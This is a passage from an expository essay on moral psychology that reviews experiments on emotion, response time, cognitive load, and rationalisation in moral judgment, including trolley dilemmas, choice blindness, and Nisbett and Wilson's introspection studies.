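Mood experiments don't settle the question either. People who had just watched an amusing video were more willing to accept pushing the man, perhaps because amusement counteracted their aversion. But elevation, the uplifting feeling from seeing someone do good, made people less willing to harm one person to save others. If negative feeling were the only thing holding people back, elevation should also have made them more willing to accept the harm.

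Psychopathy offers another test, since psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress. The psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a mechanism that makes seeing someone suffer unpleasant, and that this unpleasant feeling underlies their response to moral violations. In his studies, psychopaths had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser later reported evidence against this and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

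Even if Blair's findings held up, they would not show that emotion produces adults' verdicts. A child who isn't bothered when others cry may never learn why hitting differs from talking in class. Emotion would then be needed to learn the distinction, but an adult who had learned it might apply it without feeling anything.

### Could moral disapproval itself be an emotion?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who worked on the bitter-drink experiment, goes further than Haidt. He holds that to believe something is wrong is to have "a sentiment of disapprobation" towards it. On his account, an emotion can carry the concept of wrongness much as a mental image of a red hue can carry the thought that cherries are red. If he is right, emotion is both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment.

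One objection is that people judge some acts wrong without feeling much, and Royzman and colleagues give the example of tax evasion. Prinz can answer that a sentiment is a lasting tendency to feel, so someone who calmly calls tax evasion wrong still has the sentiment if she would be indignant at a neighbour who cheated. That answer deals with the example but makes his theory harder to test. A person could have this tendency whether or not a drink had made her feel sick, and her feelings when she judged would no longer have to produce the verdict.

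Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009) objected that the "current evidence is insufficient" to show that emotions produce intuitive moral judgments or constitute moral concepts. They accepted that seeing wrongdoing makes people angry or disgusted. But people might first take in who did what to whom, and whether it was deliberate, and judge the act on that basis. Emotion might then move them to do something about it. To show that emotion is necessary, researchers would have to block it and find that the verdict disappeared.

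Prinz claims that moral judgments depend on emotion. No experiment had shown this by 2009, and the later disgust experiments couldn't show it, because they add emotion rather than remove it. Studies of patients with brain damage come closest, but those patients still condemned many acts. The claim remains unproven but not refuted, since the patients may have kept enough emotion to support those judgments.

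### What people react to

There is much better evidence that moral violations can produce emotion. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which people who had read about a violation were more likely to complete REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving." In another study, people played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer. Unfair offers made people raise their upper lip and wrinkle their nose, as they do at a nasty taste. Some researchers think people make this face deliberately to signal disapproval.

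People may also say "disgust" when they mean anger. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) compared ratings of 40 scenarios and found that disgust was only weakly related to immorality once they controlled for anger (r = .22). In a second study, scenarios evoked disgust mostly when they implied a source of infection, such as blood or semen.

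People's beliefs about an act can change how much it disgusts them. In one study by Royzman and colleagues, readers reported more disgust and nausea at sex between siblings than at sex between unrelated people who had grown up together. In the pilot study for *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (2018), participants found the same repulsive material more disgusting when a story made someone more responsible for it.

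These findings show that emotion can follow from people's understanding of the facts, but not that it always follows from their verdict. Someone might learn that Julie and Mark are siblings, feel disgusted, and because of that disgust judge that they did wrong. The experiments with smells and drinks can't rule this out, because the disgust they produce has nothing to do with the siblings.

The evidence best supports the modest claim that emotions follow from how people understand and judge an act. Emotions may sometimes strengthen a verdict or decide a hard case, but unrelated disgust has very little effect, if any. There is little evidence that emotion normally causes moral verdicts. Haidt's model could still be right without this causal claim, but he would have to give up the link between intuition and feeling. People could condemn the siblings immediately, without conscious reasoning,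 and feel disgusted only afterwards.

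## Do moral judgments come fast, and does time to think change them?

Haidt claims that people condemn an act at once and think about it only afterwards. If so, neither hurrying them nor making them wait should change their verdicts much. Psychologists have tested this mostly with sacrificial dilemmas such as the switch and the footbridge, because Joshua Greene's dual-process theory predicts that time to think will change people's answers.

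According to Greene's theory, the thought of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others triggers an automatic negative emotion, which inclines people to judge the push wrong. Slower, controlled thinking, in which they compare five deaths with one, inclines them to approve of it. The emotion usually has the stronger effect in the footbridge case. Throwing a switch triggers little emotion, so people usually judge it by the number of deaths.

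Psychologists call the approving verdict "utilitarian," after the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They call the forbidding verdict "deontological," after theories in which some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The labels describe only the answer, so a person can give the "utilitarian" one by approving of the push without accepting utilitarianism or having heard of it.

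Greene and Haidt agree that intuitions come first, but Greene thinks private reasoning regularly produces the judgments that approve of a sacrifice. If he is right, people with less chance to think should approve of fewer sacrifices.

### Brain scans and response times

The theory grew out of two experiments that Greene and colleagues (2001) reported in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each, nine undergraduates lay in a brain scanner and answered 60 dilemmas. They had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and judge the proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate."

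The researchers classed a moral dilemma as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, unless the harm came from deflecting an existing threat. Pushing the man and taking one patient's organs to save five others both fit this definition. They classed other moral dilemmas as impersonal, such as whether to throw the switch or keep the money from a lost wallet. A third set of dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

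Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, people also took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, while the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Greene compared this to the difficulty of naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. People who approve of the push take longer because they have to override an automatic response.

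The scans are weaker evidence than they may seem. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the activity differed between kinds of dilemma, not between people who approved and people who didn't. Reading about a push may upset people more than reading about a switch, even if being upset doesn't affect their verdict. A 2004 study by Greene's group did compare answers within difficult personal dilemmas, and found more activity in a region associated with cognitive control when people approved. This supports the theory more directly, but a scan can't show that the activity caused the verdict.

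The difference in response times turned out to be an artefact. In 2009, McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma and found that some of the personal dilemmas described harms with no good purpose, which nearly everyone quickly rejected. Suppose, for illustration, that people take six seconds to answer a real dilemma, whichever way they answer, and three seconds to reject a pointless harm. If half of the "inappropriate" answers come from pointless harms, the "inappropriate" answers average 4.5 seconds, while the "appropriate" answers still average six because almost nobody approves of pointless harms. Approval then looks slower, although it is no slower in any real dilemma.

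Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the correction and called it "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work." He argued that the theory could still be right even if his definition of "personal" was wrong, and he cited other evidence, including the patients with emotion-related brain damage who approve of more sacrifices. Some of that evidence is less clear than he suggested. He said a 2008 study by Moore, Clark and Kane linked approval to greater working memory capacity, but Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, report that the study found no such general link.

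A simpler explanation for slow answers is that people who give an unusual answer have probably felt pulled both ways, and settling that conflict takes time whether or not they do it by reasoning. Tinghög and colleagues describe work by Jonathan Baron and others in which approval was slower only where it was rare. When a dilemma split people evenly, both answers took equally long. Baron and Gürçay then combined 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict people's verdicts.

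The response times do show a trace of the effect Greene was looking for. In Moore, Clark and Kane's data, people who approved of a direct killing typically answered as fast as people who disapproved, but more of their answers were extremely slow. This suggests that approving sometimes involves extra conflict, but it doesn't show that reasoning resolved the conflict.

### Thinking about something else

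A better test is to interfere with people's thinking. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 82 people difficult personal dilemmas. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless you smother your own crying baby. For part of the experiment, participants also had to watch a stream of digits and respond whenever a 5 appeared.

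*Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, in Scientific American, explained that if approving of a sacrifice takes controlled thinking, having to watch for 5s among the digits should make approval slower and rarer. Approval slowed by about three quarters of a second, while disapproval didn't slow. But people approved of as many sacrifices while watching for 5s as they did otherwise.

The delay is evidence that controlled thinking has something to do with approval. But if that thinking produced the approval, we would expect at least some people to lose track of their reasoning and default to "no." The extra time may have gone into checking or justifying an answer they already favoured.

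A further analysis by Greene makes this more plausible. He divided participants into those who approved of many sacrifices to save a larger number of people and those who approved of few. Without the digits, the first group approved faster than they disapproved, and the second group disapproved faster. Greene suggested that a version of the theory that allows for such individual differences might explain this.

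### Deadlines and delays

Researchers can also control how long people have to answer. The best-known early experiments, by Suter and Hertwig (2011, as summarised by Tinghög and colleagues), supported Greene. In the first, some of the 67 participants had to answer under time pressure. In the second, the researchers asked some of the 80 participants to answer as fast as possible and others to deliberate carefully. The hurried participants were more likely to forbid the harm in difficult personal dilemmas, but not in impersonal ones. Cummins and Cummins, with 508 participants across several experiments, also found that a deadline made people approve of fewer sacrifices.

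Tinghög and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had 35 seconds to answer each dilemma. The others had no deadline but had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Besides the switch and the footbridge, participants judged two other cases. In one, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. In the other, passengers in a sinking lifeboat can survive by throwing an injured person overboard.

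In a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students, half watched a silent video while trying to ignore words on the screen, and some of them also had to remember seven-digit numbers as they answered. The rest had easier versions of these tasks. Each student judged one of two versions of the lifeboat case. In the second version, the injured person would otherwise have survived. The table gives the percentage who said it was morally right to cause the one death.

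| Dilemma | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | Harder task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, first version | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, second version | – | – | 23% | 18% |
| Average across dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither difference in the averages was statistically significant (p = .103 for time and p = .110 for the harder task), and they point in opposite directions. The clearest effect of time on any one dilemma was in the footbridge case, and it goes against Greene's account. He expects the emotional "no" to be strongest there, but hurried people approved of the push more often than people who had to wait.

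Some of the hurried people may not have understood the story. The footbridge text is about 120 words long, so if the time limit included reading, they had little time left to think. Careless answers would move the results towards an even split, which fits the rise from 15% to 25% for the footbridge. But the rise from 59% to 66% for the switch moves away from an even split, so carelessness can't explain the whole pattern.

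More seriously, 35 seconds may be too long to stop people from thinking. To check that hurrying people works, Tinghög and colleagues used a puzzle about drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. Hurried people more often chose the bowl with more coloured beans but a worse chance of winning (33.8% against 18.3%). But they had only seven seconds for the puzzle, so the result shows that a tight deadline can make people rely on a first impression, not that the 35-second deadline did.

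The large study might have missed a small effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, which is well above the average found since. In 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total, researchers hurried, distracted or tired people, or encouraged them to reflect. The average effect was g = 0.06 in the direction Greene predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), where g is d with a correction for small samples. With an effect of that size, if we picked one person at random from those who had more chance to think and one from those who had less, the first would be more favourable to the sacrifice about 52% of the time.

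The average effect is 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, where Greene expects the strongest effect. Small studies with results against the theory also seem to be missing from the journals. Correcting for the missing studies, much as Landy and Goodwin did for disgust, brings the overall average to −0.02.

*Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere* (Houston, 2010), a Harvard master's thesis that was not published in a journal, reports four online experiments with a total of 686 people. Neither memorising strings of characters nor answering under a deadline made participants approve of fewer sacrifices.

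The theory could still be partly right. In studies where a check confirmed that the manipulation had worked, the average effect is 0.11 and statistically significant. Results also vary between studies by more than chance would explain, so extra time may matter for some people or cases. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) notes that in some research the effect of a deadline depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500.

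Experiments that distract people have given equally mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) lists several in which a memory task reduced approval of sacrificing someone. But in its own first experiment, with 102 participants, people who had to remember a harder pattern of dots were more willing to sacrifice someone when this required them to act.

### Asking twice

Comparing hurried people with unhurried people can't show whether anyone changed her mind. An average could stay the same while many people switched in each direction. The two-response method gets around this by asking each person twice:

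1. She reads a dilemma while holding something in memory, such as a pattern of dots.
2. She gives her first answer before a short deadline, with the pattern still in mind.
3. The researchers remove the deadline and the memory task and show her the dilemma again.
4. She thinks for as long as she likes and gives a final answer.

Each person either approves both times, disapproves both times, switches to approval or switches to disapproval. If approval comes from reasoning that overrides an emotional "no," most people whose final answer is "yes" should have begun with "no."

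Bago and De Neys used this method in *The intuitive greater good* (2019) and found instead that most people who approved of the sacrifice after thinking about it had already approved in their first answer, so they hadn't needed to correct a first reaction against the harm.

Some people may stick to a first answer of "no" to be consistent, even after finding a good argument for "yes," and this would hide some of the corrections that Greene expects. But a wish for consistency can't explain why so many people said "yes" the first time. A defender of Greene would have to argue that they managed to reason before the deadline, despite the dots. We can't rule that out, but reasoning that is so quick and needs so little attention isn't the slow, effortful process in his theory.

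People who forbid the harm also seem to notice the argument on the other side without much thought. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, compared dilemmas where breaking the rule against harm would save more lives with dilemmas where it wouldn't. People who followed the rule were less confident and found the decision harder when breaking it would have saved more lives. The effect was just as strong when they had a demanding second task. Białek and De Neys conclude that both verdicts, forbidding the harm and accepting it, have an intuitive basis.

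Gürçay and Baron reached a similar view. In their model, both answers come to mind from the start, and the choice between them depends on how strongly the person and the dilemma favour each. The model still has two processes, but reasoning doesn't have to come second for someone to choose to save more people.

### Separating two tendencies

All of these experiments count answers to dilemmas in which a person must either approve of the harm or forbid it, and those answers don't show why someone approves. One person may approve of pushing the man because she cares about saving five lives, and another because killing doesn't trouble him much. Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to separate these reasons with process dissociation, a technique from memory research.

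They added dilemmas in which the act would cause worse harm than it prevents, so concern for consequences and a rule against harm both favour rejecting it. In the usual dilemmas, the act brings a net benefit, and only the rule favours rejecting it.

The technique assumes that a person's answer follows the consequences with probability U. When it doesn't, a rule against harm determines the answer with probability D. When neither does, she accepts the harm. So she rejects harm without a net benefit with probability U + (1 − U) × D, and harm with a net benefit with probability (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives U, and D follows:

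U = (share of harms rejected without a net benefit) − (share rejected with a net benefit)

D = (share rejected with a net benefit) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects 90% of harmful acts without a net benefit and 50% of those with one. Then U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. These values mean that she bases her answer on the net benefit 40% of the time, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm about 83% of the time.

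Suppose two people both approve of 70% of the harms with a net benefit, but the first rejects 90% of the pointless harms and the second rejects only 30%. Counting those approvals would make them equally "utilitarian," but the first has a U of 0.6 and a D of 0.75, while the second has a U of 0 and a D of 0.3. The second person approves of harm equally often whether or not it has a net benefit, so his approvals reflect a weak aversion to harm and no attention to the benefits.

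U measures how much a person's answers depend on whether the harm does more good than damage. D measures how often she rejects harm when that comparison hasn't decided her answer. Neither number measures how long she took or whether she felt anything or reasoned. A high U doesn't make her a utilitarian, since most other moral theories also count the number of lives saved as a reason.

Quinlan and Cohen object that the numbers also depend on assuming that people make no mistakes, because the technique counts every answer that departs from the consequences as a sign that the person wasn't following them. Someone who cares only about consequences but presses the wrong button 10% of the time would reject 90% of the pointless harms and 10% of the useful ones, so her U would be 0.8. Her D would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, even though she has no rule against harm.

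A general reluctance to intervene can also raise D if rejecting the harm always means doing nothing. A later version, the CNI model, measures that reluctance separately, but Quinlan and Cohen argue that it still doesn't account for mistakes.

Process dissociation gives Greene's theory a more precise prediction, which is that distraction should lower U. It did when Conway and Gawronski had students memorise strings of characters. But 12 studies, including theirs, measured U while distracting, hurrying or stressing people or encouraging them to reflect. Across all 2,577 participants, the average effect on U is 0.11 in the direction Greene predicts, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

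Reflection doesn't have to favour consequences, either. The title of *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* states a finding that counts against the idea that respect for rules is the unreflective part of moral judgment. This shouldn't be surprising, because "you promised" and "he never agreed to die" are reasons too, and a person who stops to think may think of them as easily as the number of lives at stake.

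### What a fast verdict shows

The small effects of time and distraction fit Haidt's view that private thinking rarely overturns a verdict, but they don't establish it. A delay of half a minute is a poor substitute for a week of worrying about a decision, or for an argument with a friend. Many participants may also have seen trolley cases before and already reached a verdict. And if people reason their way to an answer before the deadline, more time will make no difference, so the results will match Haidt's prediction even though reasoning produced the judgment.

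A person can reach a verdict quickly and still have reasons for it. Someone who immediately says that the bystander should throw the switch may say so because five deaths are worse than one, a reason that takes no longer to grasp than the story itself. The process-dissociation studies give some evidence that hurried judgments respond to such reasons. If sensitivity to benefits depended on slow thinking, hurrying or distracting people should have reduced U sharply, but the average effect was small at most.

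A quick verdict may also rest on reasoning the person did long ago, as with the examiner who worked out years earlier why copying is wrong. Nor does a slow verdict show that the person reasoned her way to it. She may hesitate because she has conflicting feelings, or because she has already reached a verdict and is looking for reasons to support it.

The speed of moral judgments counts against the claim that people reach each verdict by consciously working through an argument. That matters for Kohlberg's account of moral judgment and for the part of Greene's theory in which approval comes from slow reasoning. It matters much less for rationalists who claim only that people judge for reasons. To test that claim, researchers need to change the facts that people cite as their reasons, not the time they have to answer.

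## Rationalisation: are the reasons people give the reasons that moved them?

The obvious way to find out whether someone judged for a reason is to ask her. She can hardly explain her judgment before making it, so her answer will come afterwards, but it is a rationalisation only if the reason she gives did not produce the judgment.

Suppose Nora sees a colleague open a letter addressed to someone else and immediately thinks he is doing wrong. That evening a friend asks her why.

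Nora's report may be true. Perhaps she thought "that's private" as her colleague tore the envelope, condemned him because of that thought, and is now repeating it to her friend.

She may instead reconstruct a plausible reason. She remembers only that the act seemed wrong, so she infers that it must have bothered her because letters are private and people usually object when others read them. This may well be correct, even though her friend could have made the same guess. But if an old dislike of the colleague is what moved her, she is rationalising.

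Or she may give an invented reason, such as that the letter contained someone's medical results, a fact she learned only in the afternoon. That may be a good reason to condemn her colleague, but it can't have produced the verdict she reached in the morning.

Nora could sound equally sincere in all three cases. To tell them apart, psychologists need evidence about what moved her that doesn't depend on her own account.

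### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set out the method behind most of the later research. Researchers change one feature of a situation for some people but not others, check whether the two groups respond differently, and ask people what influenced them. If the feature made a difference and people don't mention it, their explanations are at least incomplete.

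In one of these studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

The stockings did not differ in weave, so a real difference in weave can't explain these choices. But the last pair may have seemed better woven because of its position, and people may have chosen it for that reason. Someone who cited the weave would then have correctly reported why she chose the pair, even though she was mistaken about the weave itself. Showing that position affected the choices doesn't establish whether it did so in this way or another.

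In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs hinted at a later answer. For example, the pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, the hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all of the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

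These explanations may be partly true. At those rates, about half of the students who gave the expected answer after a hint would have given it anyway. For the others, the hint may have worked only because they already knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the general problem that a factor can be necessary for a response without being its most important cause.

They propose that when people explain their own responses, they usually don't remember the process that led to them. Instead, they judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk.

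The women rated the applicant's intelligence, flexibility and likely sympathy with clients, and said how much they liked her. They then estimated how each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

The women's estimates correlated .94 with the real effects of the five facts on their ratings of intelligence. The correlations for the other three ratings were between −.31 and .14, so those estimates were a poor guide to the real effects. The people who had not seen the file did about as well on intelligence (.98) and as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. So even on their view, an explanation that someone constructs afterwards can be true.

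The test is cruder than the high correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts, so it can't show whether a particular woman who was put off by the spilled coffee knew that it had put her off. Nisbett and Wilson also chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although the researchers themselves were often mistaken about which features would have an effect.

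They accept that people know a good deal about their own minds, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended. If Nora consciously thought "that's private," she may remember it, but on their account she can't observe how that thought led to her verdict. They also expect people to identify the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will correctly give that as the reason.

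Nisbett and Wilson suggested that a correct explanation should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. In five studies by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025), people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer from the choices how each person had made them. People's reports were more accurate than informed observers' guesses, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard, and Morris and colleagues conclude that people often know how they made such choices. The result counts against the idea that people only ever guess at their own reasons, but it may not carry over to quick moral verdicts, because weighing rent against location is more deliberate than condemning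 a colleague.

### Defending the opposite answer

The clearest examples of invented reasons come from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that you have received something other than what you chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive one, and explained their choice with the photograph in hand. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one.

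Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 general moral principles, and the rest did the same for 12 statements about current controversies. One statement was that the government ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

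Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should permit it.

The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Before participants defended each answer, the experimenter summed it up in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?", to prevent misunderstandings.

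Participants noticed about 41% of the reversals immediately, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The total rises to just under half with the cases where participants said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer.

Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts to judge which side people had argued for. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the arguments also correlated with the reversed ratings (r = .71), so people who had mildly favoured one side tended to defend the other side mildly.

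These arguments can't explain the original ratings, because they support the opposite conclusion. The experiment is therefore better evidence of rationalisation than most interviews, in which the researcher never learns what moved the participant. It also shows that a fluent and sincere defence of a view is poor evidence that the reasons given produced the view. But it doesn't show how often people invent reasons for opinions they actually hold. Someone who explains her unaltered answer may be reporting her reasons accurately, even if she would have defended an altered answer just as fluently.

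Participants did not necessarily make up their arguments from nothing. Many people think that surveillance catches criminals and also that it invades privacy. If such a person reads on a form that she supports surveillance, she can sincerely cite the first consideration, which she believed all along, and be wrong only in thinking that it decided her answer.

The results are awkward for intuitionists as well as rationalists. Hall and colleagues say the results seem to support Haidt's claim that people construct their reasons afterwards. But if people had moral gut feelings about these questions, the reversed statements ought to have felt wrong to them. Haidt could answer that surveillance policy arouses weaker intuitions than incest does. People did notice reversals more often when their ratings were more extreme, which fits that answer, although reversal also moved those ratings further along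 the scale. Still, people missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9.

### Principles that follow the verdict

People often defend a moral verdict with a general principle, which makes the verdict look like more than a personal preference. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose the principle to suit the verdict. They gave 88 Californian students a version of the footbridge case in which a man could save 100 people by throwing someone in front of a trolley. For half the students, the choice was whether to sacrifice Tyrone Payton to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and for the others it was whether to sacrifice Chip Ellsworth III to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to take Tyrone for a black man and Chip for a white one.

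Students said whether the sacrifice was justified and whether they accepted general principles, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberal students approved more of the sacrifice and the principles behind it when the victim was Chip. More conservative students' answers did not differ reliably between the victims. A second study found the same pattern with a lifeboat case that varied only the victim's name. When the researchers asked some of its participants whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, 92% said no.

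In a study about Iraq, conservatives were more willing to accept the unintended killing of civilians for a greater good when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

Participants evidently didn't think race should matter. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip too. Those who read about Chip first were more favourable to both sacrifices. Across all the students, answers to the two stories correlated at .98. McHugh and colleagues proposed that applying a reason consistently is a sign that it is genuine, and these students would pass that test. But the principle they applied depended partly on whose name they had seen first. People can therefore adopt a principle as a rationalisation and then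 be guided by it in their next judgment.

Because the researchers varied the names, the difference among liberals is evidence that the names influenced their answers. Uhlmann and colleagues think this happened because liberals were especially anxious to avoid prejudice against black people, but they didn't measure that motive. In a last study, they tried to manipulate motives by having students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag," or multicultural ones, such as "diversity." Students given the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi deaths than those given the multicultural ones, while the words made no reliable difference to how students judged American deaths. But the test of whether the words affected the two cases differently only just reached significance (p = .05), and experiments with this kind of subtle prompting have often failed to replicate.

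The other results also need replicating. The samples ranged from 38 to 176 people, and apart from the first study about Iraq, the crucial p-values lie between .03 and .05. Uhlmann and colleagues averaged people's verdicts on the particular case with their ratings of the general principles, so some of the reported shift in "principles" may be a shift in verdicts about Tyrone and Chip. An average difference between groups also doesn't show which individuals the names influenced, so many of the 92% may have been right about themselves.

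Professional philosophers should be less prone to rationalisation, since Haidt names them among the few people who reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of similar moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the non-philosophers'. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of the double effect, which treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

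The order in which two stories are presented is not a reason for or against a principle, and no philosopher would cite it as one. Nisbett and Wilson had listed order among the influences people are especially likely to miss, because it seems an implausible cause of an opinion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that philosophers' principles depended partly on something other than the reasons they would give for them.

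But it doesn't follow that the philosophers were rationalising. Foot and Thomson openly began with verdicts about cases and revised their principles to fit. A philosopher who works this way should change her mind about a principle when her verdicts change. Her mistake is to trust verdicts that would have been different if she had considered the cases in another order. She would be rationalising only if she said that the principle had led her to the verdicts.

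### Rules that people follow without noticing

In all of these studies, something irrelevant influenced people without their noticing. A respectable moral principle might do so too. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by a failure to act.
- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.
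- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm she only foresees as a side effect.

The researchers used pairs of cases that differed in the feature one of the three principles concerns. People's verdicts followed all three principles. When asked to justify judging the two cases in a pair differently, people usually cited the action principle or the contact principle where it applied, but usually not the principle about intended and foreseen harm. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) sum up the result in *Our multi-system moral psychology* by saying that people can offer principled justifications for some of their moral judgments but not for others.

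When people fail to state a principle, we learn more about what caused their verdicts than when they succeed. If people had consciously applied the principle about intentions, most of them should have been able to mention it moments later. Something else, probably an intuition sensitive to intentions, must have made their verdicts differ. When people do cite physical contact, however, they may have applied that principle consciously, or they may have compared the two stories afterwards and correctly reconstructed the reason for their verdicts.

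This matters for dumbfounding, because a person who can't justify her verdict may still be following a rule, as speakers do with grammar.

A principle may fit a person's verdicts without having guided them, because several rules may fit the same few cases. For instance, people might be reacting to how vividly a story presents the victim, and in the cases tested this might happen to coincide with whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Testing this requires new cases in which the two don't coincide.

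Even if the principle about intentions does guide someone's verdicts, it may not be *her* reason. Rationalists who say that people judge for reasons they hold would presumably want her to accept the principle on seeing it stated. If she rejected it as a pointless distinction, the principle would explain her verdict much as position explains the choice of stockings. The rationalists would have a better case if she recognised it as what had bothered her all along.

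### Can rationalising be useful?

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that rationalisation has a useful function, even though it looks like a failure of self-knowledge. Habits, instincts and social norms can contain valuable information, although they influence what people do without any calculation of costs and benefits. People make some of this information available to conscious reasoning when they ask which beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour sensible, and then adopt them.

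Cushman regards rationalisation as a useful fiction. Nora, for example, may have grown up leaving other people's letters alone without ever wondering why. The norm may reflect what earlier generations learned, such as how badly people can suffer when others discover their secrets. If she now explains her restraint by saying that people need control over who knows about their lives, she is wrong about what held her back. But what she says about people may be true, and she can apply it to medical records, for which nobody taught her a rule.

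But Nora can extract only information that the norm contains. The position of a pair of stockings contains no information about their quality, and a glued slip of paper contains none about surveillance. People who explain such responses learn nothing true, though they may still be influenced by their explanations. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that participants in choice blindness experiments have even come to like the swapped-in option more.

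People who rationalise can also draw the wrong lesson from a worthwhile concern. Suppose a liberal student rejects the sacrifice of Tyrone because she is sensitive to racial injustice, but explains her answer by the principle that we must never kill an innocent person. Her concern may be a good one, but the principle doesn't express it. She then applies the principle to Chip, whose case doesn't raise that concern.

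Cushman can reply that psychologists design these experiments to mislead people, and that a habit of rationalising could still benefit people over a lifetime in which most norms and instincts are reasonably sound. That is possible, but it depends on how often people's invented reasons identify what was sensible in their behaviour, which the experiments on stockings, surveys and trolleys don't measure.

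## Can reasons change a moral judgment?

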